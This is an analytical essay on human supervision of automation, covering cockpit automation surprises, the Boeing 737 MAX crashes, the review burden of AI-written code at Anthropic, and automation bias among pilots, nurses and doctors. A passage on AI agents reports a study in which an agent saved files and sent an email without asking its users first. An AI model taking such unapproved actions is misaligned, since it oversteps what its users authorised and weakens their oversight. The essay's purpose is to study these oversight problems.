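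Bainbridge had noticed a similar weakness in procedures. They can't cover every possibility, so employers expect operators to fill in what is missing. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

Hollnagel and Dekker describe a conventional machine as a finite automaton. It has sets of inputs, outputs and internal states, with one rule that determines the next state and another that determines the next output. An input outside the set may have no effect, or the machine may misinterpret it and enter a state that nobody anticipated. The machine works properly only when the user supplies an expected input at the right moment, so its designer has in effect planned for a user who is also an automaton. For example, a caller whose problem is not among the five options on a telephone menu has no correct button to press.

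They say all these remedies assume a "worker-as-imagined", who mostly complies but becomes creative when necessary. They observe that this creativity barely has a formal role in design.

This is a useful description of how organisations think, but the authors claim more than they show. They define an irony as a solution that makes its problem worse, but the heart surgery case shows only that staff compensated for a poor design, not that patients were worse off than with the old monitors. They also give no measurements to support their claim that constraining people makes their performance more variable. Their practical advice is more convincing. They recommend asking workers what obstacles the organisation puts in their way, and what is the stupidest thing they have to do to make the equipment work. In the surgery case, an anaesthetic technician could have described the "normal" screen in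 a few minutes.

### The law of stretched systems

If automation does save effort, somebody has to decide how to use the saving. Woods's law of stretched systems holds that every system is stretched to operate at its capacity, and that people will exploit any improvement "to achieve a new intensity and tempo of activity". For example, a hospital that gives nurses faster drug pumps will also assign them more patients.

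Woods's main illustration comes from a military history of the 1991 Gulf War by Anthony Cordesman and Abraham Wagner. Much of the equipment in that war was meant to ease the operators' burden and reduce fatigue, but the historians write that commanders instead used almost every advance to demand more of the operators, faster and in more complex ways. Woods quotes the passage with the military references removed and remarks that it could have come from studies of health care or air traffic control.

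The law is hard to test as he words it. A single system with lasting slack would refute a claim about "every" system, but a defender could always reply that the exploitation hasn't happened yet or has taken a form that nobody measured. Suppose new software saves each nurse on a ward an hour per shift. Managers might admit more patients or cut staff, and either would support the law. But nurses might spend the hour talking with frightened patients, and it is unclear whether that would count as a new intensity of activity or as slack.

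Economists have studied a similar question about energy. A more efficient car makes each mile cheaper, so its owner may drive further and use up part of the fuel saving. Economists call that part the rebound. For household uses such as driving and heating, they have generally found it to be well short of the whole saving. The law of stretched systems implies, in effect, that the rebound in human effort is total. Researchers could test this by choosing a measure of workload and recording it before the new technology arrives, then again after a period fixed in advance.

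It would very probably fail such a test as a universal law. Woods attributes the effect to "pressure from performance and efficiency demands", which suggests a narrower version that applies to organisations under that kind of pressure. An army at war is an extreme case, whereas staff at a public library that buys a faster catalogue system may just have less work to do. A safety manager can still use the narrower version to judge where to expect trouble, and it allows that an organisation could decide to keep some of the slack.

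### AI-written code and the engineers who review it

At Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. The company applied to sell shares to the public in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the amended prospectus, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. From July to September, engineers each contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

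The technology news site The Decoder reported an earlier Anthropic figure of eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. If the two figures count the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. Before Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude's share of the code was in the low single digits.

Fitts's list assigned improvisation and judgement to humans, but machines can now write software, which takes both, so its entries are out of date. Its basic rule, that a task should go to whoever is best at it, has held up better. When the machine became good at writing code, the company gave it that task, as de Winter and Dodou would predict. But as Dekker and Woods would predict, this changed the engineer's job from writing code to directing and reviewing it.

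If an engineer in 2024 spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code, reading 45 times as much at the same pace would take 45 hours a day. Hiring wouldn't help, because the figure is already per engineer. The engineers must therefore be reading much faster, leaving much of the code unread, or relying on other programs to check it. Those programs are the counterpart of Bainbridge's automatic alarm, so her question of who will notice when the alarm isn't working applies to them too.

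This calculation shows only that reviewing must have changed, because none of Anthropic's figures measures reviewers' hours or fatigue. The other evidence is indirect. Richmond (2026), in *Anthropic Technical Expert*, cites a podcast interview in which Fiona Fung, who manages the Claude Code team, said that coding is "no longer the bottleneck". Something else must then be limiting the pace of work, and review is an obvious candidate, along with deciding what to build. In a study of about 400,000 coding sessions, Anthropic found that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, but this average doesn't separate time spent checking from time spent giving instructions or waiting.

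The 45-fold increase seems to support part of the law of stretched systems, since the company has clearly used the new capacity to produce more. The law also predicts that people will be as stretched as before, which output doesn't measure. Volume is also a poor measure of achievement, because a program twice as long is often worse, and The Decoder cautioned that the real gain in productivity was unclear. Anthropic sells the tool it is describing, so large numbers are good publicity, although a company that misstates facts in a prospectus risks being sued. A proper test would compare the periods before and after the tool arrived on review hours per engineer, the share of changes that no person read, and the number of faults found after release.

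Bainbridge's argument applies to these engineers only in part. A plant operator has to judge the computer's decisions while the process is running, but an engineer can run and test code before releasing it, ask Claude to explain it, or hold it back until somebody understands it. *Ironies of Automation* ends by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers but are less effective under time pressure. Reviewing code could therefore be a much better job than watching a control panel, if the reviewer sets the pace.

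That condition may not hold at a company where output per engineer has risen this quickly. Bainbridge argued that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even when this is technically inefficient. A software company could apply her rule by limiting each day's new code to what its reviewers can understand, but it would give up much of the 45-fold gain.

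Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Similarly, today's code reviewers mostly learned to recognise bad code by writing code themselves, and their successors may have to learn it another way. One Anthropic employee told the company that they had last written code about five months earlier.

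According to Europa Press, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models could improve faster than it can measure and evaluate them, and that it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened, because the relevant data arrive late. The company also says it does not expect Claude to be able to safely design and build successive generations of models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. Much of that oversight will fall to engineers who are already responsible for 45 times as much code.

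## Why does automation surprise the people who supervise it?

An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its supervisors did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. In the early 1990s, Sarter and Woods surveyed pilots of the Boeing 737-300, and about two-thirds of the 135 who replied agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them. A software engineer can hold back a change until somebody understands it, but pilots have to work out what the computer is doing while the aircraft keeps flying.

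Most of their stories concerned the flight computer, or flight management system. Pilots can type in a whole route, with altitudes and speeds along the way, on a keyboard with a small screen, and the system then flies it without further instruction. They can also use a panel of knobs and buttons to set a single target, such as a heading or an altitude, and select a mode. The mode determines which target the system follows and how it uses the engines and control surfaces to get there. Pilots had at least five ways to change altitude alone. Small text labels on one of the flight displays show which modes are active.

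Modes can also change when nobody presses a button. Suppose a pilot selects vertical-speed mode and sets a climb of 2,500 feet a minute. As the air thins, the engines can no longer sustain both that climb and the airspeed, and the aircraft slows. If it slows too much, the system automatically switches to level-change mode, which protects the airspeed and lets the rate of climb vary. The climb suddenly becomes shallower, and the main sign of the switch in the cockpit is a new text label. The survey produced 28 reports of changes like this.

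Reaching a target also changes the mode. An aircraft that climbs to 10,000 feet levels off and goes into altitude hold. If the controller then clears the crew to 14,000 feet and they set that altitude, the aircraft may stay at 10,000 feet until they also select a climb mode again.

### Mode errors and uncommanded changes

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode of a machine but is taken while the machine is in another. On one aircraft, pilots used the same display to set either a rate of descent or an angle of descent, so 2,500 feet a minute looked much like 2.5 degrees. At an approach speed of 140 knots, 2.5 degrees means losing about 620 feet a minute. A pilot who meant to set 2.5 degrees but was in the rate mode would therefore descend about four times as fast as intended. French investigators considered a mix-up of this kind one of the likelier explanations for the crash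 of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992.

In a mode error, the person does something wrong, whereas after an uncommanded change, the danger is that they won't notice and so won't respond. The two problems therefore need different remedies. Making the two descent settings look different would prevent a pilot from confusing them, but it wouldn't alert a pilot whose climb mode had just changed.

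In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot had selected a lower altitude, which normally just sets a new target. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, the same action also switched on a mode called open descent. The engines went to idle, and the system kept up the airspeed by pointing the nose down. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

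### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods studied these problems under controlled conditions with 20 airline pilots. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in regular service, with an average of about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their training on it. Each flew a 60-minute scenario from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator with working instruments. An instructor played both the other pilot and air traffic control, while a researcher behind them took notes and introduced faults.

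The researchers built the scenario around difficulties they had found in the survey and by watching ten crews in training. It included routine tasks, such as changing the route and flying a holding pattern. Other tasks tested whether pilots understood how the system worked. For example, pilots were asked to fly outward along a radio beam when the computer could only steer towards a point. During quiet stretches, the researchers also asked pilots which mode was active and what it would do next.

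Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any one routine task, but more than 14 had difficulty with each of seven other tasks. The most instructive of these was a question, asked just before take-off, about how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots.

On this aircraft, the pilot starts a take-off by pushing the thrust levers partway forward and pressing a button. The autothrottles, motors that move the levers, then push them to take-off power and keep driving them towards that position until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. After that, the pilot can set the levers as needed.

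Suppose a warning light comes on at 40 knots. The pilot pulls the levers back to idle and applies reverse thrust and the brakes. These actions would be right at 80 knots, but at 40 knots the autothrottles are still working. Unless the pilot disconnects them, the levers can move forward again as soon as the pilot lets go. The engines would then push the aircraft down the runway while the pilot tried to stop it.

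Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting the autothrottles when they gave the procedure. When the researchers asked about this directly, three of them realised what they had left out, and two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand. The four remaining pilots included the step, but one of them thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know what it was for. Three of the 16 could describe afterwards what the autothrottles do during take-off, but had not applied this knowledge when giving the procedure.

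Other probes had similar results:

| What the pilot had to know | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| The two main mode labels that appear during take-off | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
| When the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew the height, 8 knew only that it depended on height |
| How to leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft is following the landing beams | 3 knew all three methods, 7 knew none |

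The researchers also switched off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, at about 3,000 feet. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display where the guidance had been. An airliner on a normal approach loses about 700 feet a minute, so it would reach the ground from that height in just over four minutes. The glideslope marker and steering bars disappeared from the main display, but no warning replaced them, and people are slow to notice that something is missing. The only warning flag appeared on a standby instrument.

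Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots entered a new target at least once and then forgot to select a mode that would achieve it. The mistake is natural for anyone used to working with people, since a colleague who is given a new altitude doesn't need a second instruction to fly to it.

### The conditions for surprise

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, concluded that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide:

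- The machine acts without an immediately preceding instruction from a person.
- The person's understanding of how the machine works has gaps.
- The machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

One crew in the survey met all three. They had programmed a descent, but the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down. A controller had earlier held them at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and they had not changed the cruising altitude in the computer. By the time they worked this out, their speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. The system then took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. As in most such cases, according to Woods and Sarter, the crew learned of the misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour and not from the displays, which may leave little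 time to recover.

A later and larger study supports the second condition. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe analysed 178 questionnaires that asked airline pilots to explain five events in which a properly working system had done something unexpected. In the easiest case, the aircraft overshot a radio beam because it had approached too sharply, as it would have done if flown manually, and 83% of pilots gave only acceptable explanations. In the hardest, a programmed descent missed its required altitudes, and 21% did. Neither flying hours nor experience with automation predicted how well pilots did.

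That last result suggests that pilots may not pick up the details on the job. They can work around whatever they don't understand by keeping to a few familiar methods, so a gap in their knowledge may last for years. In the simulator study, some pilots discovered such gaps only in the debriefing. One said, "I never knew that I did not know this."

The third condition is harder to separate from the second. In the hardest questions from Mauro and colleagues, the computer's calculations were both complicated and hidden, so the study can't show which made the questions difficult. Woods and Sarter also didn't vary the three conditions one at a time. They inferred them from cases in which people had been surprised, so the list is best read as a well-supported diagnosis. An experiment could give the same pilots the same automation with better displays and count how many surprises remained.

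### How a surprise becomes an accident

The aviation researcher Earl Wiener coined the term "clumsy automation" for machines that help most when people have little to do and add the most work when they are already busy. For example, a flight computer saves pilots work during cruise, but if the controller changes the runway near the airport, one of them has to look down and type in the change.

Woods and Sarter connect this with what they call the escalation principle. The worse the trouble or the faster the pace, the more information people have to gather, interpret and pass on to one another. If the machine also needs instructions or explanation at that moment, people have less time to deal with the emergency.

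Experienced pilots partly protect themselves by choosing when to use which controls. In the simulator, 13 of the 14 used the panel to intercept a radio beam at low altitude, because it is quick and lets them look up. Five of the six trainees used the keyboard. At 29,000 feet, with time to spare, most experienced pilots used the keyboard for an unplanned descent and most trainees used the panel. Sarter and Woods write that trainees tended to choose the highest level of automation whatever the situation, but the descent result contradicts this. It does suggest that pilots learn from experience when they have time to type, even if they don't learn how the computer calculates a descent.

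When these defences fail, the result can be what Woods and Sarter call a "going sour" accident. It starts with a minor problem from which the crew could easily recover. A misreading leads to an unsuitable instruction, the automation carries it out, and the crew respond to a situation they have misunderstood. In effect, the crew and the automation together manage the aircraft into danger. The Bangalore crash fits this pattern. The automation was still controlling the engines as the aircraft neared the ground, whereas on Air France flight 447 in 2009 the autopilot had disconnected and left the crew to fly by hand.

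They found designers tended to respond to such events by saying the equipment had "performed as designed" and the crew had behaved erratically. Both statements may be true, but neither explains why a competent crew would find the equipment's behaviour so hard to follow.

One test for a going-sour accident is whether reviewers ask, in hindsight, why nobody put the available information together. This is a poor test because reviewers who know the outcome ask that about nearly every accident. A better test would require records showing that, before anything had gone seriously wrong, what the crew expected the machine to do differed from what it was set to do. Flight recorders and cockpit recordings can often supply that evidence.

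### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions they tended to push a raised nose even higher. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS operated while pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, and it relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still read high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

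On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the aircraft left the runway at Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, an automated system called MCAS began pushing the nose down. It did so more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time until the last few, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people aboard.

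Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The crew had switched off the electric trim, which moves the stabiliser, but the stabiliser was still set for a descent, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. The recorder shows the electric trim working again about half a minute before impact, which suggests that somebody had switched it back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

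*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published by America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in September 2019, compares these events with the safety assessment that Boeing had made using guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and counter it with the ordinary controls, that doing so would take no exceptional skill or strength, that they would immediately trim away any extra force on the column, and that they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. On this basis Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major", two grades below catastrophic.

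Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But it did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the control column did not shake and the instruments did not disagree. The accident crews had to make sense of these symptoms and the stabiliser's movement at the same time, and some of the symptoms suggested an airspeed problem.

Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, also examined the assumed response times in its final report on the Lion Air crash, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the accident crew took about eight, according to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*. The crew could not have recognised MCAS by name because they did not know it existed, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Boeing Max design and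 pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). According to a finding reproduced by AirInsight, part of the delay arose because the crew were reacting to the growing force on the control column, and their first response was to pull against it.

The extra five seconds alone did not cause the crash. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before, had also taken about eight seconds, and landed safely. Their captain cut off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut it off again. This test showed which system was responsible. The accident crew kept correcting the effects of the fault each time they returned, without addressing the cause.

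The case meets all three conditions for surprise, although "weak feedback" needs a broad reading. The cockpits were full of alarms, but none of the alerts the NTSB lists indicated that software was moving the stabiliser because of a bad sensor. Adding another alarm in response to the accidents could easily have made matters worse.

A simpler explanation is that Boeing let one faulty sensor trigger a powerful system repeatedly. Software that compared the two sensors and shut itself off when they disagreed would probably have saved both aircraft, even if their pilots knew little about it. That is a good objection to treating the MAX mainly as a problem of displays or training. The account of surprise instead explains why the pilots were not as dependable a safeguard as the safety assessment had assumed. It is unclear how much better another crew might have done, and the NTSB said it did not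 analyse the pilots' actions in its recommendations.

### How far the cockpit evidence goes

The study had 20 pilots, so each accounts for five percentage points, and any comparison involving the six trainees is unreliable. Some of the figures are based on even fewer people. Sarter and Woods report that 54% knew the consequences of losing the glideslope signal, which is impossible with 20 pilots but would fit seven out of 13. They don't explain the difference. The pilots were also volunteers, and a single observer recorded their behaviour without video.

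The result for the aborted take-off has a more specific weakness, because the pilots sat at the start of the runway and described what they would do instead of actually aborting a take-off. A pilot who left the autothrottles out of the description might still feel the levers move and hold them back. Some who remembered the step at leisure might also forget it in an emergency.

Asking pilots questions during a flight can change the awareness being measured. Sarter and Woods criticize a rival method for this, one that freezes the simulator and quizzes the pilot, because pilots can infer from a question what is worth thinking about. They kept their own simulation running, but asking pilots which label would appear next still drew attention to the labels. This probably made the pilots look more aware than they would have been without the questions, so the bias runs against the study's conclusion.

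The cockpits date from the early days of such systems, and since then manufacturers have changed the displays and airlines have changed the training. Fatal accidents per flight have also fallen a long way, while computerised cockpits have become standard. If these common surprises were very dangerous, one would expect the accident rate to have risen. Woods and Sarter accept that automation has made flying safer in some respects. They also accept that going-sour accidents are rare, because skilled crews usually catch the problem and an accident needs several other things to go wrong as well.

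This explanation is plausible, and the Lion Air crew that landed safely is an example of it, but someone who had greatly overestimated the danger could offer the same explanation. The falling accident rate can't show which is right, because engines, ground-proximity warnings and weather forecasts improved over the same decades. It does rule out automated cockpits being more dangerous overall than the ones they replaced, so the surprises are better understood as part of the risk that remains.

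### Drivers and users of AI agents

Car drivers now supervise automation with far less training than pilots receive. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reproduces the problem in a driving simulator. The automated car steered towards a collision with a motorcycle without warning, as a real car might if its sensors missed the motorcycle. The driver could learn of the failure only by watching the road. The researchers had told drivers beforehand that the system might cause collisions, so the drivers were better prepared than somebody whose car has worked perfectly for a year.

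AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as sending email or editing files, meet the first condition almost by definition, because they take many steps after a single instruction. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. In one task, the agent planned a two-day schedule and saved it as a file without telling the students. Eight of them said this surprised them. The schedule was useful and the file was harmless, but they had not known that the agent would write to their folders.

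In another task, the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor without showing a preview, and all 20 students complained. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret" and distinguish it from automation surprise, because the students understood what the agent had done and mostly thought the email was adequate, but wished it had asked first. The distinction is useful, but the experiment blurs it because the task was to draft and send an email. One student acknowledged having told the agent to send it and still expected a pause. That student had evidently misjudged what the agent would do with the instruction, and most cockpit surprises begin with the same kind of mistake.

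Automation sometimes surprises its supervisors long after it acts. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites a case in which the company Lovable's coding agent wrote a login check that let in the people it should have kept out. Nobody noticed the fault, and it went into more than 170 apps.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. In some tasks, the fault made an automatic check fail, with a comment identifying the problem. In others, the faulty code passed the check, although the researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions. When the faulty code passed, participants failed to fix it in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

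Better programmers caught more of the silent faults, but people with more experience of AI agents did not. Mauro and colleagues found a similar pattern among pilots, and the reason may be similar too. Users who never find out that they missed an agent's fault cannot learn from it. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, their success with silent faults rose from 28% to 51% in the next three, although practice may explain some of the gain.

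A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task with a failed check, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop holds up in a larger study, one correct task from an agent may be enough to make its supervisor stop looking closely.

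## What happens to people's judgement when the machine is wrong?

The programmers who passed faulty code were checking work that an agent had already finished. Many machines instead give advice before a person decides, and designers rely on that person to reject bad advice. Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, call this the typical "safety valve" for software that will sometimes fail. It may fail because its designers could not foresee every situation, or because they simplified the problem to save time or money. This safeguard works only if the person can still judge the situation well after seeing the machine's advice.

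### Thirty pilots and a bad route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested this with 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot worked through four cases in which a flight had to change its route because of storms. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning tool:

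- In the sketching version, the pilot built a route on a map one point at a time, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- In the on-request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- The automatic version had both features, but it also displayed a suggested route at the start of each case.

The third case was a summer flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered over a wide area. The computer suggested a route to the east, between two severe storms that might grow and merge, although a route to the west was clearly better. It chose the eastern route because it treated the weather forecast as certain. This is brittleness, a sudden failure when events reach or pass the limits a system was built for.

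One of the ten pilots with the sketching version chose the poor eastern route, compared with three of the ten with the on-request version and four of the ten with the automatic one. Smith, McCoy and colleagues wrote in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the experiment, that one design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan, which means four pilots compared with one. If five of the 20 pilots in the sketching and automatic groups would have chosen the eastern route with either version, random assignment would still have split them at least as unevenly as four to one about 30% of the time.

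Better evidence comes from how the pilots reached their decisions, which they described aloud as they worked. In the first case, all 30 went north around a storm, and 18 of the 20 who could get suggestions took the computer's route, which turned back towards the destination close to the storm's forecast edge. Only two of the ten sketching pilots chose that route, and six stayed farther north. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance.

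Layton and colleagues traced the difference to how each version made pilots plan. Pilots who sketched routes had to choose the next leg at the point where the aircraft could turn, so they zoomed in on the map. There they could see how close the leg came to the storm, which led them to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country and saw that it cleared the storm. All of the northern routes were reasonable in this case, so failing to question the forecast did no harm. In the third case, questioning it would have revealed the fault in the computer's suggestion.

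Pilots with the automatic version still considered alternatives. In the third case, nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one general direction, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three of those with the on-request version. Several drew a western route but discarded it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near the end. They then went back to the computer's route without checking the weather around it as carefully. One said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western route to the one he had just chosen. Layton and colleagues therefore considered "overreliance" too shallow a label to guide a designer. These pilots had already considered alternatives, so telling them to do so would have achieved little.

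Taking the suggestions away would have caused other errors. One sketching pilot chose the bad eastern route without help, by picking whichever next leg looked clearest and never comparing east with west. Another went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. In the second case, four of the ten sketching pilots chose a southern detour into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions, 19 went north.

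Another weakness of the experiment, besides its size, is that every pilot did the cases in the same order. Those with the automatic version had therefore seen two good suggestions before the bad one. That is realistic, since a tool that gave bad advice from the start would not stay in use for long. But it means we can't tell how much of the effect came from the bad suggestion itself and how much from the good ones before it.

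The researchers then repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground (*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*). Smith et al. concluded from both groups that a suggestion that appears early, while people are still forming their own view, can affect how they read the situation as well as which option they choose. If the suggestion is poor, it can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

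### Nurses and misleading predictions

Three decades later, Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods ran a much larger experiment of this kind in health care, published in *npj Digital Medicine* as *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025). They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review the records of 10 past patients and judge whether each was heading for an emergency. The participants worked without AI and with three kinds of AI help: a prediction of how likely an emergency was, annotations on the patient's data that explained the prediction, and both together.

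With all three, participants did better than without AI when the AI was most correct, and worse when it was most misleading. The gains were more than 50% and the losses around 100%, relative to performance without AI. These figures aren't the share of patients judged correctly, so a loss of 100% doesn't mean that every nurse got the case wrong.

The pattern matches that of the pilots, but in a larger sample. However, nearly all the participants were students, who may have been less confident than an experienced nurse about overruling a prediction. They also judged patients from records. A nurse at the bedside can notice that a patient looks grey or has stopped making sense, which is evidence the AI has not influenced.

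### Testing the pair on cases where the machine does badly

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) uses "joint activity" to mean any task to which more than one agent, human or machine, contributes. Joint activity testing, which Morey and Rayo developed at Ohio State University, measures how well people and machines perform together as cases get harder.

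A tester first chooses a measure of performance and a measure of how challenging each case is. People then work through cases on which the machine does well, moderately and badly, both with and without its help, and the tester plots their performance against challenge. If the line for people with the machine slopes down gently, the pair copes fairly well with harder cases. A line that starts high and then drops steeply indicates brittleness. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page promoting the method to industry, adds that the graphs show how a team trades speed against accuracy.

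Testing this way is useful because an average can hide the steep drop. In an invented example, nurses judge 70% of patients correctly without AI, 90% with AI when its prediction is sound, and 30% when it is misleading. If one prediction in 20 is misleading, nurses with AI will be right 87% of the time overall. A trial on ordinary patients would show a large improvement, and few people would notice that a small group of patients had become much worse off.

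The opposite mistake is also possible. If half the test cases had misleading predictions, the same nurses would be right only 60% of the time, and the AI would look worse than no AI. Joint activity testing deliberately includes misleading predictions, so it can show how much harm they do but not how often they will occur. A hospital needs both figures to decide whether to use the system, and it can learn the frequency only from its own patients.

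The method's more ambitious aim is to predict how a team will handle untested cases. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, say they designed it to make such extrapolation easier. The graph helps if performance declines steadily as the cases get harder, but much less if the decline is abrupt, because a line through ten cases gives little warning of a sharp drop just past the tenth. The tester also has to rank the cases by difficulty, and a case that is hard for the machine may be easy for the person, or the reverse.

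### How many hazards get through?

How much a second observer improves safety depends on what they notice that the first does not. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) applies this idea to a test of how well AI models recognise laboratory hazards. The test's developers had concluded that the models were not safe enough to deploy because they failed to identify more than 70% of hazards. Radpour replies that the number of hazards a laboratory misses does not depend on the model's score alone, because a researcher is looking for them too.

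In Radpour's example, the person catches 80% of hazards and the AI catches 70%. If their misses are independent, the person misses a fifth of the 30% that the AI misses, so 6% of hazards go undetected. That is far below the 20% the person would miss alone, even though the AI is worse at the task than the person.

Now suppose the person relies on the AI. They deal with every hazard it flags but search less carefully for others, so they catch only 40% (an invented figure) of the hazards it misses. The AI still misses 30% of hazards and the person now misses 60% of those, so 18% of all hazards get through. Almost all of the benefit is gone, although the AI is as accurate as before.

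| Share of the AI's misses that the person catches | Hazards that get through |
|---|---|
| 80%, if the misses are independent | 6% |
| 40%, the invented figure | 18% |
| 33% | 20%, the same as the person alone |
| None | 30% |

If a person catches 80% of hazards when working alone, the pair does worse than that person only if the person catches less than a third of what the AI misses. The person could therefore become considerably more complacent before adding the AI made things worse. Adding the AI is even safer when the person is performing badly. In Radpour's other example, a tired researcher on a night shift catches half of all hazards. Even if that researcher caught nothing that the AI missed, 30% of hazards would get through with the AI, compared with 50% without it.

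All of this assumes that people act on every correct warning. Radpour treats false alarms as a minor problem, but Woods and Sorkin's model of alarms gives reason to think they matter more. An operator who has learned that only one alarm in 26 is real will start to ignore alarms, and then miss some of the hazards the machine detected.

A person and an AI can also miss the same hazards when neither relies on the other. A colourless gas in an unlabelled bottle may be hard for both the researcher and the AI to recognise. If the AI missed every hazard the person missed, adding it would leave 20% of hazards undetected, as before. Testers therefore have to measure how far the misses overlap, which requires testing the person and the AI on the same cases.

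Radpour accepts that the greatest danger is people deferring to an AI that is wrong, but argues that an AI used only to advise or audit will mostly make different errors from a person's. The flight-planning experiment casts doubt on this argument for AI that advises. The tool there only gave advice, but it failed to check the forecast, and its suggestions made pilots less likely to question the forecast themselves. An audit that comes after the person has reached a judgement should keep the person's errors more separate from the AI's. Critiquing tools, which comment on a person's own plan, work roughly this way.

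### Doctors who received wrong advice

Several researchers have since knowingly given doctors wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had at least 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

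Doctors who saw only the original recommendations averaged 85% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw some flawed ones averaged 73%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. That gap is averaged over all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points. The doctors' training had included how to evaluate AI output critically.

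The trial had no group working without AI, so it compares bad advice with good advice and can't show whether the doctors would have done better with no advice. If the unmodified recommendations raised the first group's scores, part of the gap between the groups came from the second group missing that benefit rather than from harm caused by bad advice.

Experience may offer limited protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. But among Layton and colleagues' pilots, neither the amount nor the type of flying experience appeared to be related to performance.

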